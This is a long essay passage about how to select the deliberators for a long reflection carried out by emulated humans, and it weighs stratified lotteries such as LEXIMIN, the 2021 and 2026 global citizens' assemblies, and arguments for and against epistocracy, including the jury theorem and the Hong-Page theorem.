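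Some members may also find it harder to disagree aloud. In a classic experiment, people hear several others give an obviously wrong answer and then have to give their own. Henrich and colleagues cite an analysis of such studies from 17 societies, which found that people in Western societies conformed less than people elsewhere. These are averages, and many Indonesians conform less than many Americans. But in a group with a Western majority, the members most likely to hold a minority view might also be the most likely to give way. It would help if members wrote down their views before each discussion, so that they could commit to a view before hearing the majority's, and voted secretly afterwards.

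## How many deliberators are needed and how a lottery would pick them

The number of deliberators matters as well as their variety, because people who hold a minority view are less likely to give way when someone else in the room shares it. How many would be enough depends on what the organisers want. Surprisingly few people can show how humanity divides on a question. More are needed to be fairly sure of including someone from a small community, and more again to give that person some allies.

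### What more seats would buy

Suppose that everyone who gets an invitation accepts it, so a lottery produces a true random sample. If a fraction p of humanity holds some view, the fraction of deliberators who hold it will typically miss p by about

√(p(1 − p) ÷ k)

where k is the number of seats. Statisticians call this the standard error. On an evenly divided question, it is 5 percentage points with 100 seats and 1.6 points with 1,000. About 95% of draws fall within two standard errors, so a group of 100 would usually have between 40 and 60 people on each side. The size of the population doesn't appear in the formula, because it makes almost no difference once the population is much larger than the sample. A hundred random people describe humanity about as well as they describe one large city.

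This is good enough for many purposes. If 70% of humanity held a view, its supporters would be a majority in practically every random group of 100 and in about 85% of random groups of ten.

Small groups fare much worse. The chance that a random draw misses a group entirely is

(1 − p)^k

A lottery that draws 100 people from all of humanity has a 37% chance (0.99^100) of picking nobody from a group that makes up 1% of the population. If humanity consisted of 100 groups of equal size, the draw would leave about 37 of them out. To have a 95% chance of including at least one member of a group whose share of humanity is p, the organisers need ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p) seats. That is 299 seats for a 1% group and about 3,000 for a 0.1% group, which would still have more than eight million members.

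One member may not be enough to represent a minority, because minorities disagree among themselves and, as Mansbridge argues, their members often won't speak up unless others from the group are present. A lottery needs about 630 seats to have a 95% chance of picking at least three members of a group that makes up 1% of the population.

| Seats | Typical error on an evenly divided question | Chance that a 1% group has nobody | Chance that it has at least three members | People per seat |
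|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16 points | 90% | 0.01% | 820 million |
| 100 | 5 points | 37% | 8% | 82 million |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 0.004% | 99.7% | 8.2 million |

The last column also gives the threshold for proportional entitlement, under which a group deserves one seat for every n ÷ k of its members, where n is the whole population and k is the number of seats. With 100 seats, a group needs about 82 million people to deserve one. The world's roughly 16 million Jews would deserve about a fifth of a seat, and a random draw would include a Jewish member about 18% of the time. Under this principle, a group that small has no grounds for complaint if none of its members is chosen, however much the decision matters to them. WCA's *Our Model*, a draft plan for a world assembly, would raise the number of seats to 171 and fill each from a different region. It gives the population of a region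 as 38–40 million, although dividing today's population by 171 gives about 48 million.

Emulation makes extra seats expensive. At one cent per neuron, scanning a brain would cost $860 million, so scanning 3,000 deliberators would cost $2.6 trillion. If each scan cost $860,000, the total would be $2.6 billion, which many governments could afford.

A large group also finds it harder to hold a conversation. *Global assemblies*, a page by the Global Citizens' Assembly, which organised a world assembly held in 2026, defends a membership of around 100 on the ground that smaller groups talk better. Emulated deliberators would have more time to get round this. A deliberator who spent a week alone with each of 999 colleagues would need 19 subjective years, leaving most of a century for everything else.

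### From the letter to the panel

Organisers can also include a small group without adding seats. If they reserve one of 100 seats for a group that makes up 1% of the population, the chance of missing it falls from 37% to zero, provided that somebody in the group is willing to serve. A lottery with constraints like this is called a stratified lottery. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) describes how it usually works. The organisers invite thousands of people picked at random, and those who accept form a pool. The organisers then set quotas, usually as ranges, such as 19 to 21 women on a panel of 40. Finally, a computer program draws from the pool a panel that meets all the quotas.

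Quotas conflict with another attraction of lotteries, that everyone has the same chance of being picked. Suppose eight urban people and two rural people volunteer, and the organisers reserve two of the four seats for rural people. Both rural volunteers are certain to serve, while each urban volunteer has a 0.25 chance of getting one of the other two seats. Without the quota, all ten would have a chance of 0.4. A different lottery couldn't narrow the gap, because every panel that meets the quota contains both rural volunteers.

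Whether this is unfair depends on whether people's chances are measured from the invitation or from the pool. Suppose the pool came from invitations to 400 urban and 400 rural people, of whom 2% and 0.5% accepted. An invited urban person's chance of getting a seat was 0.02 × 0.25, or 0.005. An invited rural person's chance was 0.005 × 1, which is the same, because the quota exactly cancelled the difference in willingness. But a rural woman who is eager to serve still has four times the chance of an equally eager urban woman.

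### Raising the lowest chance first

When a panel must meet several quotas at once, a volunteer's chance of being selected can vary greatly depending on how the program draws the panel, even if the pool and quotas stay the same. Older programs mostly added people one at a time, choosing at random at each step among the volunteers who seemed unlikely to cause a broken quota later. This greedy method usually found a panel that met every quota, even though finding one is a hard computing problem, but it didn't control each volunteer's chance of being selected.

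LEXIMIN, the algorithm that Flanigan and colleagues built to replace it, sets volunteers' chances of serving before drawing anyone. It assigns a probability to each feasible panel, meaning one that meets all the quotas. A volunteer's chance of serving is the total probability of the panels that include her. LEXIMIN chooses the probabilities to make the lowest chance among the volunteers as high as possible. It then raises the second-lowest chance as far as it can without reducing the lowest, and continues upwards in the same way.

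For example, suppose eight people volunteer for a two-person panel that must have one man and one woman, and one religious and one non-religious member. The pool has three religious women, three non-religious men, one non-religious woman and one religious man. Any of the three religious women can serve with any of the three non-religious men, which makes nine possible panels. The other two people can serve only with each other, which makes a tenth. If the organisers picked one of the ten panels at random, those two would each have a 10% chance of serving, while everyone else would have a 30% chance. LEXIMIN would instead give their panel a 25% chance and divide the remaining 75% equally among the other nine, so that all eight people have a 25% chance of serving.

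After LEXIMIN has raised the lowest chance of selection as far as possible, it raises the next lowest, and so on. Suppose a panel of three needs one person each from a city, a town and a village, and the pool has six city people, three townspeople and one villager. Only one of the six city people can be picked, so the lowest chance can't be more than one sixth. A program that maximized only this minimum could give one townsperson a chance of two thirds and the other two one sixth each. LEXIMIN would give each of them one third.

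Real pools allow far too many panels to list. There are about 10²⁹ ways to choose 20 people from 250, and the number is usually still enormous after the quotas rule most of them out. LEXIMIN therefore starts with a few feasible panels and finds the fairest lottery over those. It then searches for another panel that would make the lottery fairer, adds it, and repeats until no panel would help. A fairly short list is provably always enough.

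Flanigan and colleagues compared LEXIMIN with LEGACY, a widely used greedy program, on data from ten citizens' assemblies in Europe and North America. In nine of them, LEGACY gave some volunteers almost no chance of selection. In the largest pool, 1,727 people volunteered for 110 seats, so the average chance was 6.4%. The lowest chance for any volunteer in that pool was at most 0.03% under LEGACY and at least 2.6% under LEXIMIN. LEXIMIN took 67 minutes to run for that assembly on an ordinary computer, and between one second and seven minutes for each of the others. Across all ten, the lowest chance under LEXIMIN was between 26% and 65% of what it would have been if all volunteers had an equal chance. In the median assembly, nearly half of the volunteers had a lower chance under LEGACY than anyone had under LEXIMIN.

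LEXIMIN maximises the lowest chance of selection, so it necessarily did best on that measure. It also did better on broader measures that it isn't designed to optimise. The Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, was 5 to 16 percentage points lower in nine of the ten assemblies.

The volunteers LEGACY rarely picked mostly had several traits that were over-represented in the pool, such as a university degree in a pool full of graduates. In the one assembly where the researchers checked, the two programs represented combinations of traits, such as young women, about equally well. So LEXIMIN is much fairer to volunteers, but there is little evidence that its panels represent the public better.

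It also doesn't limit the high chances of selection that tempt people to lie about their traits. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) discusses a rule called Minimax, which limits the highest chance instead. People then gain less by lying, but the rule often leaves many honest volunteers with no chance of selection.

The public can at least watch a lottery of this kind. For an assembly in Michigan, Flanigan and colleagues helped convert LEXIMIN's probabilities into a list of 1,000 panels numbered 000 to 999, with some panels listed more than once. Lottery machines then drew the three digits live. Volunteers could look up how many of the panels they were on, and someone on 47 of them knew their chance of being selected was 4.7%. If such a draw were broadcast worldwide, viewers could see that nobody had picked the deliberators by hand, though they couldn't tell from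 it whether the pool was any good.

### Correcting for people's reluctance

The lottery that Flanigan and colleagues proposed a year before LEXIMIN, which aims at nearly equal chances for the whole population, favours volunteers from groups that rarely accept. If q is a volunteer's response propensity, the lottery gives them a weight of 1 ÷ q, and their chance of a seat is

k × their weight ÷ the total weight of the pool

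In the urban and rural pool, each urban volunteer has a weight of 1 ÷ 0.02, or 50, and each rural volunteer has a weight of 200. The weights add up to 8 × 50 + 2 × 200, or 800. With four seats, the formula gives each urban volunteer a chance of 4 × 50 ÷ 800, or 0.25, and each rural volunteer a chance of 4 × 200 ÷ 800, or 1. The quota produced the same chances, but the formula doesn't require reserving seats.

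A theorem in the paper states when this works in general. It depends on the quantity

α = q* × r ÷ k

where r is the number of people invited and q* is the response propensity of the most reluctant person in the population. This is the number of volunteers per seat that the organisers could expect if everyone were as reluctant as that person. As α grows, everybody's chance of serving gets at least arbitrarily close to k ÷ n, the chance they would have in a perfect lottery. The panel also stays close to the right number of members from every listed group.

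The theorem assumes that everyone has some chance of accepting, that this chance is known, and that every listed group is large enough to deserve a seat. To estimate each person's chance from recorded traits, the researchers assume that people respond as if they were flipping several weighted coins. One coin stands for reasons that could stop anybody, and each of the others stands for a trait, such as age or education. The person accepts only if every coin comes up heads. Organisers know the traits of people who accept but not of people who ignore the letter, so the method compares those who accept with a survey of the general population.

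Flanigan and colleagues tested the method on Climate Assembly UK, whose letters reached about 60,000 people and drew 1,715 volunteers for 110 seats. The lowest estimated propensity among the volunteers was 0.78%, which makes α about 4.25. Every group in the main analysis had an expected number of seats within one of its fair share, and no panel the program produced missed a group's fair share by more than five seats. They then built an artificial population of 60 million people from survey answers. The new lottery gave everyone in it a nearly equal chance, while the greedy method gave some people less than half the fair chance and others 1.3 times the fair chance. But the simulation treated the estimated propensities as the true ones, so it didn't test whether the estimates were accurate.

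The main analysis left out one trait, concern about climate change. People who were not at all concerned were due 6.5 of the 110 seats, but only four had volunteered. If the letters reached such people in proportion to their numbers, about one in 900 of them accepted, compared with one in 35 people overall. Even selecting all four would have left two or three of the group's seats empty.

Invitations to be scanned would probably produce many groups like this. If the most reluctant people accepted at a rate of 0.25%, the organisers of a 100-seat group would have to invite 170,000 people to match the British assembly's α. If the rate were one in a million, they would have to invite 425 million people. If some people would never accept, the theorem guarantees nothing. Flanigan and colleagues wrote in the LEXIMIN paper that the model's assumptions were incompatible with how organisers currently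 work.

### Groups that nobody listed

Quotas protect only the groups that the organisers thought of. A panel can have the right number of women and the right number of young people but no young women. Organisers can't set a quota for every combination, because there are soon far more combinations than seats. *Boosting Sortition via Proportional Representation* (2024) looks for a lottery that gives everyone the same chance of selection and still protects groups without naming them. It uses a measure of how alike any two people are, so that a computer can aim for a panel that represents no group badly for its size. But somebody still has to define that measure and decide, for example, whether a Javanese rice farmer is more like a Javanese banker or a Vietnamese rice farmer.

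Another way to protect unlisted groups is to use the most random lottery that the quotas allow, as *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) proposes. In the two-seat example, each of the ten feasible panels would be equally likely, so individuals would lose the equal chances that LEXIMIN gives them unless the organisers fixed those chances beforehand. But the lottery wouldn't rely on a short list of panels that might always put the same two people together. The paper reports good results for combinations of traits and for constraints that nobody had set. The lottery also leaves the organisers no discretion once they have set the quotas, so outsiders have less to be suspicious of.

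A group too small to be entitled to a seat on a single panel could also get one over a series of panels. *Temporal Panel Selection in Ongoing Citizens' Assemblies* (2026) examines how a permanent assembly can give large groups their share of every panel and small groups a share over time. This suits fast emulations, because ten successive panels of 100 people, each serving for a subjective decade, would fill 1,000 seats in a little over five weeks. A community of 8.2 million would then be entitled to one seat on one of the ten panels. But its member would miss the decision that mattered most to the community if that decision was made in another decade.

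Selection also has to allow for people who leave. *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* points out that some members of ordinary assemblies drop out on or around the first day, which can break the lottery's quotas. In a group of ten emulations, one departure could remove the only farmer or the only Muslim. The organisers could scan a few reserves for each important trait, though some of them might never serve.

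### A lottery for the whole world

The closest thing to a real test is the Global Assembly of 2021, in which 100 people from 49 countries spent 68 hours over 11 weeks discussing the climate crisis online. *Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis* (Curato, Chalaye and colleagues, 2023) evaluates it. Curato had chaired one of the assembly's advisory committees, so the evaluation isn't fully independent, but it openly describes what went wrong.

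The organisers drew places before they drew people. An algorithm picked 100 points on the map, favouring areas where more people live and capping the share of the most populous countries. The organisers then looked for a community organisation near each point. These organisations, called community hosts, were supposed to recruit several people within 200 kilometres of the point. This produced a pool of 675. A second lottery took one person from each point so that the 100 together matched humanity on a few traits. Judged by those traits, it did well:

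| Trait | World (%) | Members (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Female | 49.6 | 50 |
| Under 25 | 20.6 | 20 |
| 60 or over | 18.1 | 17 |
| No schooling, or left before 12 | 32.5 | 32 |
| Left education at 20 or later | 16.0 | 21 |
| Thinks climate change is a global crisis | 58.9 | 60 |

The world figures for age cover people aged 15 and over. The largest gap, five points for higher education, is about what chance alone would produce in a random sample of 100.

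The draw of places shows that chance can leave out or overrepresent smaller groups. Japan and Mexico, with more than 120 million people each, got no point, while Singapore, with fewer than six million, got one. A country with 1.6% of the world's people has about a one-in-five chance of getting none of the 100 points, so there is no reason to suspect a fault in the algorithm. But if seats were allocated in proportion to population, Japan and Mexico would each have had at least one. The lottery also missed Haiti, the Bahamas and the Pacific islands, which are among the places most affected by climate change.

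Local recruitment departed much further from the plan. The rules required at least two degrees of separation between hosts and members, but Curato and colleagues found that some members were their hosts' friends or colleagues. Hosts had good reasons for not following the rules. The pandemic ruled out knocking on doors in many communities, and one Latin American host said that approaching strangers in the street was too dangerous. Some hosts worked far from their assigned point, and hosts in authoritarian countries struggled to recruit strangers for an online political event. As a result, a person's chance of joining depended heavily on whether they knew somebody in the recruiting organisation, and no quota corrected for that.

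The members' stated opinions matched humanity's because the organisers had told each host to recruit four people who thought climate change was an emergency and two who didn't. About a third of the final 100 members said it was not a global crisis. Yet when the evaluators analysed the small-group discussions, they found no climate denial and no deep criticism of capitalism. The evaluators suspect that the choice of expert evidence narrowed the debate. Members with doubts may also have kept quiet, or the survey question may have measured indifference more than disagreement.

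These problems would be worse for emulation. A host who asks a friend to agree to a brain scan is asking for much more trust than one who asks a friend to join some video calls. The organisers would also want to work in fewer places, because each would need people and equipment to preserve brains. Neighbours tend to resemble each other, so ten people from one town usually tell the organisers less about humanity than ten people from ten towns. National assemblies already face a milder version of this problem. *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) studies how organisers can choose towns before they choose people, while also trying to keep the number of towns small.

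A successor to the 2021 assembly met in early 2026 to discuss food and climate. According to Global Citizens' Assembly's *The Civic Assembly*, the organisers planned to draw 105 members from at least 60 countries, with limits on the number from any one country or region and a slightly better chance for people in the countries most vulnerable to climate change. Hosts would again recruit the candidates, five to ten for each place. The plan kept recruitment by hosts, the stage that caused most of the trouble in 2021, but made it less likely that the most vulnerable countries would be left out.

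Democracy Without Borders' *How 105 citizens helped shape the world's food and climate agenda* (2026) reports that the 105 members agreed on 22 recommendations, each with at least 85% support. Its author, who works for one of the foundations behind the assembly, presents this agreement as a success. It may be one, but agreement would also have been high if hosts had again recruited like-minded people, and we can't tell from the vote totals whether they did.

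### Which traits get quotas, and who decides

Giving vulnerable countries extra seats is a moral choice. It favors the people with the most to lose, and someone could reasonably prefer strict equality. Every list of quotas contains choices like this, and the algorithm that selects the deliberators can only carry them out.

De Pryck, Chalaye and colleagues, in *The Global Climate Assembly*, distinguish the view that an assembly should include people of every age, sex, class and place from the view that it should include every important idea, whoever holds it. They think the two go together, because people's backgrounds are linked to their political attitudes. DemocracyNext's *before the assembly*, a guide for organisers, recommends matching the public on demographic traits and, in some contexts, on attitudes.

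For a long reflection, attitudes seem more important, since what people believe about God or death bears directly on the verdict. But attitudes are much easier to fake than age, which an organiser can check against a birth certificate. Deliberators may also change their beliefs, as Sri did, so a quota for beliefs guarantees only the mix of beliefs at the start.

Even if organisers set a quota for every trait, they would still have to choose among them, because quotas can conflict. In one of the ten assemblies in the LEXIMIN study, organisers set targets for only four kinds of trait and had 825 volunteers for 75 seats, but no panel could meet all the targets. They had ranked the targets, so the least important one went unmet. In a group of ten, each seat is a tenth of the total, so quotas would conflict much sooner. Somebody would have to decide, for example, whether matching the population's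 religions matters more than matching its ages.

At present the organisers of an assembly make these decisions. They could put the decisions to the public in a worldwide survey, but somebody would have to write the questions. They could also ask a panel of ordinary people, none of them scanned, to set the quotas for the deliberators, but that panel would need its own selection rule. Choosing the panel by a plain lottery with no quotas would avoid an endless series of panels choosing panels, though only people willing to serve would take part. More kinds of people would probably agree to a few weekends of meetings than to a scan.

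The choice could decide the outcome on some questions, such as what society owes to emulations. Without a quota for people who doubt that emulations feel anything, almost everyone in the group might already believe that they do. If the organisers set such a quota and could fill it, the group would hear the doubters' case.

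## Choosing by lottery or choosing the wisest

Quotas make sense if the deliberators ought to resemble humanity. Someone who cared more about reaching the right answer might not hold a lottery. If the group has to decide whether emulations feel anything, ten people who reason well about minds might do better than a fair mix of believers and doubters. Cole Wyeth and Wei Dai argued about this choice in 2025 in the comments on Wyeth's post about emulation.

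### The exchange between Wyeth and Wei Dai

Wyeth didn't think it would be a disaster if some emulated people never worked out what they ought to want, since many living people never do. He wrote that at worst the organisers would have to select the first few batches carefully for philosophical competence, so that an early misconception didn't become permanent.

Wei Dai agreed that this would relieve his main concern. He feared that people with the resources of whole stars or galaxies would do terrible things with them, or might merely waste most of them. But he expected many people to oppose a hand-picked group because its members' values would not be representative of humanity. For example, he said atheists would be heavily over-represented, because philosophical competence is highly correlated with atheism or perhaps causes it.

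Neither Wei Dai nor Wyeth proposed a lottery. Wei Dai thought emulating carefully selected people was "somewhat ok" if someone could solve the political problems, but he feared that power might corrupt even wise people. He found the idea a lot scarier than his own plan, which was to pause AI until people understand how philosophy makes progress. Wyeth also feared cruelty on a vast scale, but hoped careful selection and good regulation would prevent it. He was less concerned about wasting 10–20% of what the future could hold, because his first aim was to stop everyone from dying.

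Wyeth also said that if he were emulated early, he would probably try to upload a lot of rationalists in the second batch, meaning members of the online community where he and Wei Dai were talking. He may be right that they reason well, but most people find it easier to recognise good reasoning in people who already think like them.

### Rule by the knowledgeable

Political philosophers call rule by the knowledgeable "epistocracy". In *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, Jason Brennan (2011) defends a moderate version in which citizens must show some competence before they can vote. He imagines a jury that ignores the evidence and convicts, another that relies on bizarre conspiracy theories, and a third that convicts a man for being a Muslim. He thinks the defendant has no duty to accept any of these verdicts, even one that happens to be correct. Brennan concludes that it is unjust to force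 a high-stakes decision on people if the decision-makers are incompetent or morally unreasonable, and he applies this to voters as well as jurors.

The argument is stronger for deliberators than for voters. A country can vote out a bad government, but nobody could undo a mistaken decision to fill the galaxy with minds that suffer. Each member of a group of ten would also have a tenth of the say over everyone's future, while a single voter has a tiny share of power.

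The philosopher David Estlund accepts much of this. He thinks that political questions have better and worse answers and that some people know more of the better ones. But in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2009) denies that their knowledge entitles them to rule, and he calls the inference from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy. For example, a doctor's skill does not give him the right to operate on a patient without her consent.

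Estlund holds that a justification for political power must be acceptable to every qualified point of view. He disqualifies some views, such as the belief that one's own race should rule the others, but a view can be mistaken and still qualify. Even if the pope has a pipeline to God's will, he says, it doesn't follow that anyone may coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine. Likewise, even if a group of atheist philosophers is right that there is no God, a devout woman in Java can reasonably doubt that people who reject her faith are experts on how to live. On Estlund's view, their expertise gives them no authority over her because of her doubt.

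Brennan also discusses Estlund's demographic objection, which is that people who pass a test of competence may share biases that nobody has noticed. Ingham and Wiens, in *Demographic Objections to Epistocracy*, extend it with a medical comparison. Statins reduce the risk of heart disease, but people who take them may have more heart disease than people who don't, because doctors prescribe them to patients already at risk. Similarly, competence may improve everyone's judgement, yet competent people may still judge worse than others if whatever made them competent also gave them some damaging trait.

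A philosophy test could select worse judges even if training in philosophy helps everyone who gets it. Suppose that people judge an issue correctly 60% of the time, that the training adds 10 percentage points, and that a sheltered life subtracts 20. If 90% of the people who pass the test have led sheltered lives, they will be right 52% of the time on average (60 + 10 − 18). If only 20% of the people who don't pass have led sheltered lives, they will be right 56% of the time (60 − 4).

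These numbers are invented. Ingham and Wiens conclude only that we have no reason to expect either group to do better, because finding out would require an independent way of knowing which answers are correct. The organisers of a long reflection would have even less to check their answers against than a political scientist studying elections.

Brennan replies that every way of assigning power has this kind of flaw. Voting ages also exclude some competent people, and a reasonable person could suspect adults of hidden biases against the young, yet few people think voting ages are a terrible injustice. But children grow up, and a citizen who failed Brennan's exam could study and take it again. If the organisers wanted only the ten wisest people, nearly everyone who qualified would still be left out, and there might be no second group.

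### What a majority of ordinary judges can do

A defender of the lottery can reply that a group may judge well even if its members are nothing special. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet proved a result now called the jury theorem. Suppose n people, where n is an odd number, vote on a question with two possible answers, one of which is right. Each person is right with probability p, and their errors are independent. The probability that the majority is right is

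P = Σ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

where the sum runs over every i greater than n ÷ 2, and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i people are right. If p is above one half, P approaches 1 as the group grows. If p is below one half, P approaches 0.

| Judges | Each is right | The majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 60% | 75% |
| 11 | 70% | 92% |
| 101 | 60% | 98% |
| 101 | 45% | 16% |

The majority of a group of 101 mediocre judges is therefore right more often than the majority of 11 good ones. If scans were cheap enough, the organisers could make up for a lack of wisdom by adding more people. But the last row shows that adding people makes the majority less likely to be right when each person is more likely to be wrong than right. With 1,001 judges who were each right 45% of the time, the majority would be right less than once in a thousand votes.

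Estlund thinks democracy needs some tendency to find good answers, but he doesn't think the theorem can provide it. Many political choices have more than two options, and even when a vote is between two, the best option may not be one of them. Individuals also have to be noticeably more likely to be right than a coin flip. Estlund says that 1,000 people who are each right 51% of the time are almost certain to produce a correct majority, but the probability is only about 73%. It takes about 10,000 people to reach 98%.

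His third objection matters most for a long reflection. People can easily do worse than a coin flip because their views are systematic, and a bad system of views gives wrong answers repeatedly. In a deeply racist society, a random sample of citizens would be reliably wrong about race. The philosophers of that society might be no better, so the objection doesn't automatically favour choosing the wisest.

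The errors must also be independent, and people who grew up with the same religion or read the same newspapers tend to make the same mistakes. Copies of one emulation would be an extreme case. People chosen by a worldwide lottery would make more independent errors than philosophers trained in similar departments, though a century of talking to one another would make any group's errors less independent.

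### Whether diversity beats ability

Lu Hong and Scott Page published a theorem in 2004 that seems to make a stronger case for variety. They summarised it as "diversity trumps ability". The political theorist Hélène Landemore made it central to her argument that large and varied groups of citizens tend to decide better than small groups of experts.

Hong and Page treat a person as a rule for improving on a proposed solution. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, gives an example with four solutions, a, b, c and d, worth 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 and 1. The first solver can only improve a to b and c to d, and the second can only improve b to c. The first solver does better on average. But starting from a, two copies of the first solver would stop at b, while the two different solvers would go from a to b, then to c, then to d.

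According to the theorem, under certain assumptions, a large enough group picked at random will outperform an equally large group of the best individual solvers. Abigail Thompson (2014) showed in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* that this is false as stated, because the theorem must also assume that no two solutions are equally good. She argues that the corrected version is trivial. It assumes an unlimited supply of identical copies of each solver. With six kinds of solver, fifty random picks will probably include all six, but the best fifty of 10,000 random picks will almost certainly all be copies of the single best solver. The assumptions already guarantee that all six kinds together always find the best solution and that no single kind always does.

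Thompson says the theorem does not apply to hiring, because real people are not exact copies of one another. An emulation project, however, is one of the few places where somebody could choose fifty copies of the best candidate. The theorem gives a reason not to do this, though there are already common-sense reasons not to.

Hong and Page also ran a computer simulation in which a group of ten search procedures picked at random from 6,840 beat a group of the ten best. Thompson reproduced this result. But when she built groups with the greatest possible diversity, by Hong and Page's own measure, they did worse than the median random group. She concludes that the simulation shows the value of randomness, not diversity. That would still suit someone who favours a lottery, but she also points out that the task was artificial and that simply checking every solution would beat all the groups.

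Only a modest point survives, which is that a second way of thinking helps when the first gets stuck. Sri, the rice farmer, might notice something that ten philosophers had missed. Romaniega points out that even this requires every solver to rank the solutions the same way. When Sri and a secular colleague disagree about whether children need religion, each may think the other's improvement makes the solution worse.

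### Looking for moral experts

If there are answers to find, the organisers still need to know who is good at finding them. Professional ethicists are an obvious group to consider. In a 2014 study, the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust compared 198 ethics professors with other philosophers and with professors in other fields. They asked the professors about eight issues, including voting, eating meat, giving to charity and keeping in touch with their mothers, and checked some of the answers against records of behaviour. The ethicists had stricter views on some issues, such as eating meat, but they did not clearly behave better than both of the other groups on any issue.

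Someone can see what is right and fail to do it, so this is weak evidence about ethicists' judgement. The evidence matters more for deliberators who would control vast resources, since Wei Dai's worry is partly about what people do with power. In *Against Epistocracy*, Moraro (2018) similarly criticises Brennan for confusing voters' competence with their trustworthiness.

Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman also tested philosophers' judgement more directly by giving professional philosophers and other people pairs of moral puzzles, such as whether someone may kill one person to save five. The order of the puzzles should not affect people's verdicts, but it did, about as much for philosophers as for everyone else. It also influenced which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. In a later experiment, telling some participants to pause and consider other ways of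 describing the case did not reduce this effect. Philosophers who claimed expertise on the issue were no less affected by the order.

These puzzles are quick and artificial. Expertise in ethics might consist of noticing a bad argument after weeks of work, which no short questionnaire would detect. The experiments show that a doctorate and a specialism in ethics are not enough to identify a moral expert, but they don't show that moral experts don't exist. Another critique of Brennan, also called *Against Epistocracy*, raises a similar problem by pointing to a strong link between knowing a lot about politics and being dogmatic about it.

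The effect of choosing philosophers on the group's religious views is much easier to measure. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, which mostly covered philosophers in English-speaking countries, about 67% accepted or leaned towards atheism and 19% towards theism. Roughly three-quarters of the world's people identify with a religion. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because some people belong to a religion without believing in a god, but that can't explain so large a gap. Ten people drawn at random from humanity would typically include seven or eight with a religion, while ten philosophers drawn at random from the survey would include about two theists, with a 12% chance of none.

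Wei Dai left open whether competence causes atheism or only goes along with it, and the survey can't settle this either. Most of its specialists in the philosophy of religion are theists. They have probably thought about God more than their colleagues, but many may have chosen the subject because they already believed. Atheists who choose philosophy could likewise do so because they already disbelieve.

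### How the choice depends on what values are

How to interpret the gap between philosophers and the public depends on whether moral questions have correct answers. Suppose 70% of humanity holds some view, but only 30% of the most competent thinkers do. If the question has a correct answer that competence helps people find, the difference is evidence that most of humanity is wrong. But if the question is only about what people value, the most competent thinkers are an unrepresentative sample that understates humanity's support for the view by 40 points.

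Condorcet's theorem and Hong and Page's theorem both assume the first possibility, since a judge can be right 60% of the time only if there is a right answer. Under the second possibility, a larger lottery is still useful, but only because it measures humanity's values more accurately.

Wei Dai and Wyeth discussed two positions that are harder to choose between. The first is that there are no facts about what everyone should value, but there are facts about how a person should turn confused feelings and conflicting intuitions into consistent preferences. Competent people might then be better at working out their own values, but that wouldn't make them good at working out Sri's. The second is that neither kind of fact exists, and each person can only reflect until they make up their mind, in a way that depends on their own psychology. Wyeth said the second position was basically right. If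 so, sending a philosopher in Sri's place would replace her values with the philosopher's, however carefully the philosopher reasoned.

Wei Dai asked whether it was acceptable to base a plan on a contested view of ethics when philosophers are unlikely to settle the question in time. Wyeth answered that his plan didn't depend on the second position, because if there is a correct way to complete one's values, some of the emulations might find it or later build an AI that could. In the PhilPapers survey, about 62% of philosophers favoured moral realism, the view that there are moral facts independent of what anyone thinks, and 26% rejected it. But using that majority to justify choosing philosophers would assume that philosophers are good at finding the answer, which is part of the dispute.

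Van der Haak, in *The Incompatibility of Moral Relativism and Brennan's Argument for Epistocracy*, considers a form of relativism in which the majority's values determine what is right in a society. Experts would then have to consult the public to learn any moral facts, so van der Haak concludes that Brennan's case fails. He assumes this relativism without proving it, and it would have odd results for a long reflection. If humanity counts as one society, deliberators who reasoned their way to an unpopular conclusion would be wrong until enough people outside agreed with them, and a good worldwide survey would be a better way to find out what is right.

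Some questions have correct answers on any of these views, such as the factual question of whether a policy would cause famine or the logical question of whether two principles can conflict. Competence matters for those questions even if values are only what people hold. The organisers can't completely separate them from questions of value, but they could give the wise more influence over the factual and logical ones.

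### Combining the two

One mixed design is a lottery among people who meet a minimum standard. American courts do something like this when they call jurors at random and then dismiss those who are biased or clearly unable to serve. A lottery of this kind also fits Brennan's more cautious claim, which is only that incompetent people shouldn't rule, not that experts should.

An easy test distorts the group much less than a hard one, just as refusals do less harm when most people accept. If half of humanity is religious, and 85% of religious people and 95% of everyone else pass a basic test, religious people would still make up 47% of those who pass.

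The bar could exclude people who can't follow an argument or restate an opponent's view fairly. Given Wei Dai's fear, it should probably also exclude people with a record of cruelty, even if they are good at philosophy. But somebody has to write the test, and Brennan admits parties and interest groups would try to capture it. The public could choose the standards, although a majority might then define a minority's beliefs as incompetence.

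Emulation would also let the organisers draw people by lottery and teach them logic, history and science before the deliberation began. Brennan's voters don't have this option, but at 1,000 times human speed, ten subjective years of study take less than four calendar days. Van der Haak mentions Steinar Bøyum's argument that Brennan's principle may give citizens a duty to educate themselves rather than justify excluding them. But if education itself makes people less religious, schooling would produce some of the same imbalance as selection. A fair curriculum would need teachers from several traditions.

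Wise people could also serve as advisers without votes. The political philosopher Thomas Christiano (not Paul Christiano, who proposed modelling one person's verdict) thinks citizens should choose a society's aims and leave the means to legislators. Van der Haak compares this to a boat owner telling the captain where to sail. A group chosen by lottery could likewise decide humanity's aims and ask specialists what would happen if humanity pursued them.

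A long reflection is mostly about what humanity should aim for, so advisers on ethics would have to discuss aims. They could influence the result without voting, by choosing which arguments the members heard. The evaluators of the 2021 Global Assembly suspected that the choice of expert evidence had narrowed its debate. Letting members who disagreed appoint their own advisers would help.

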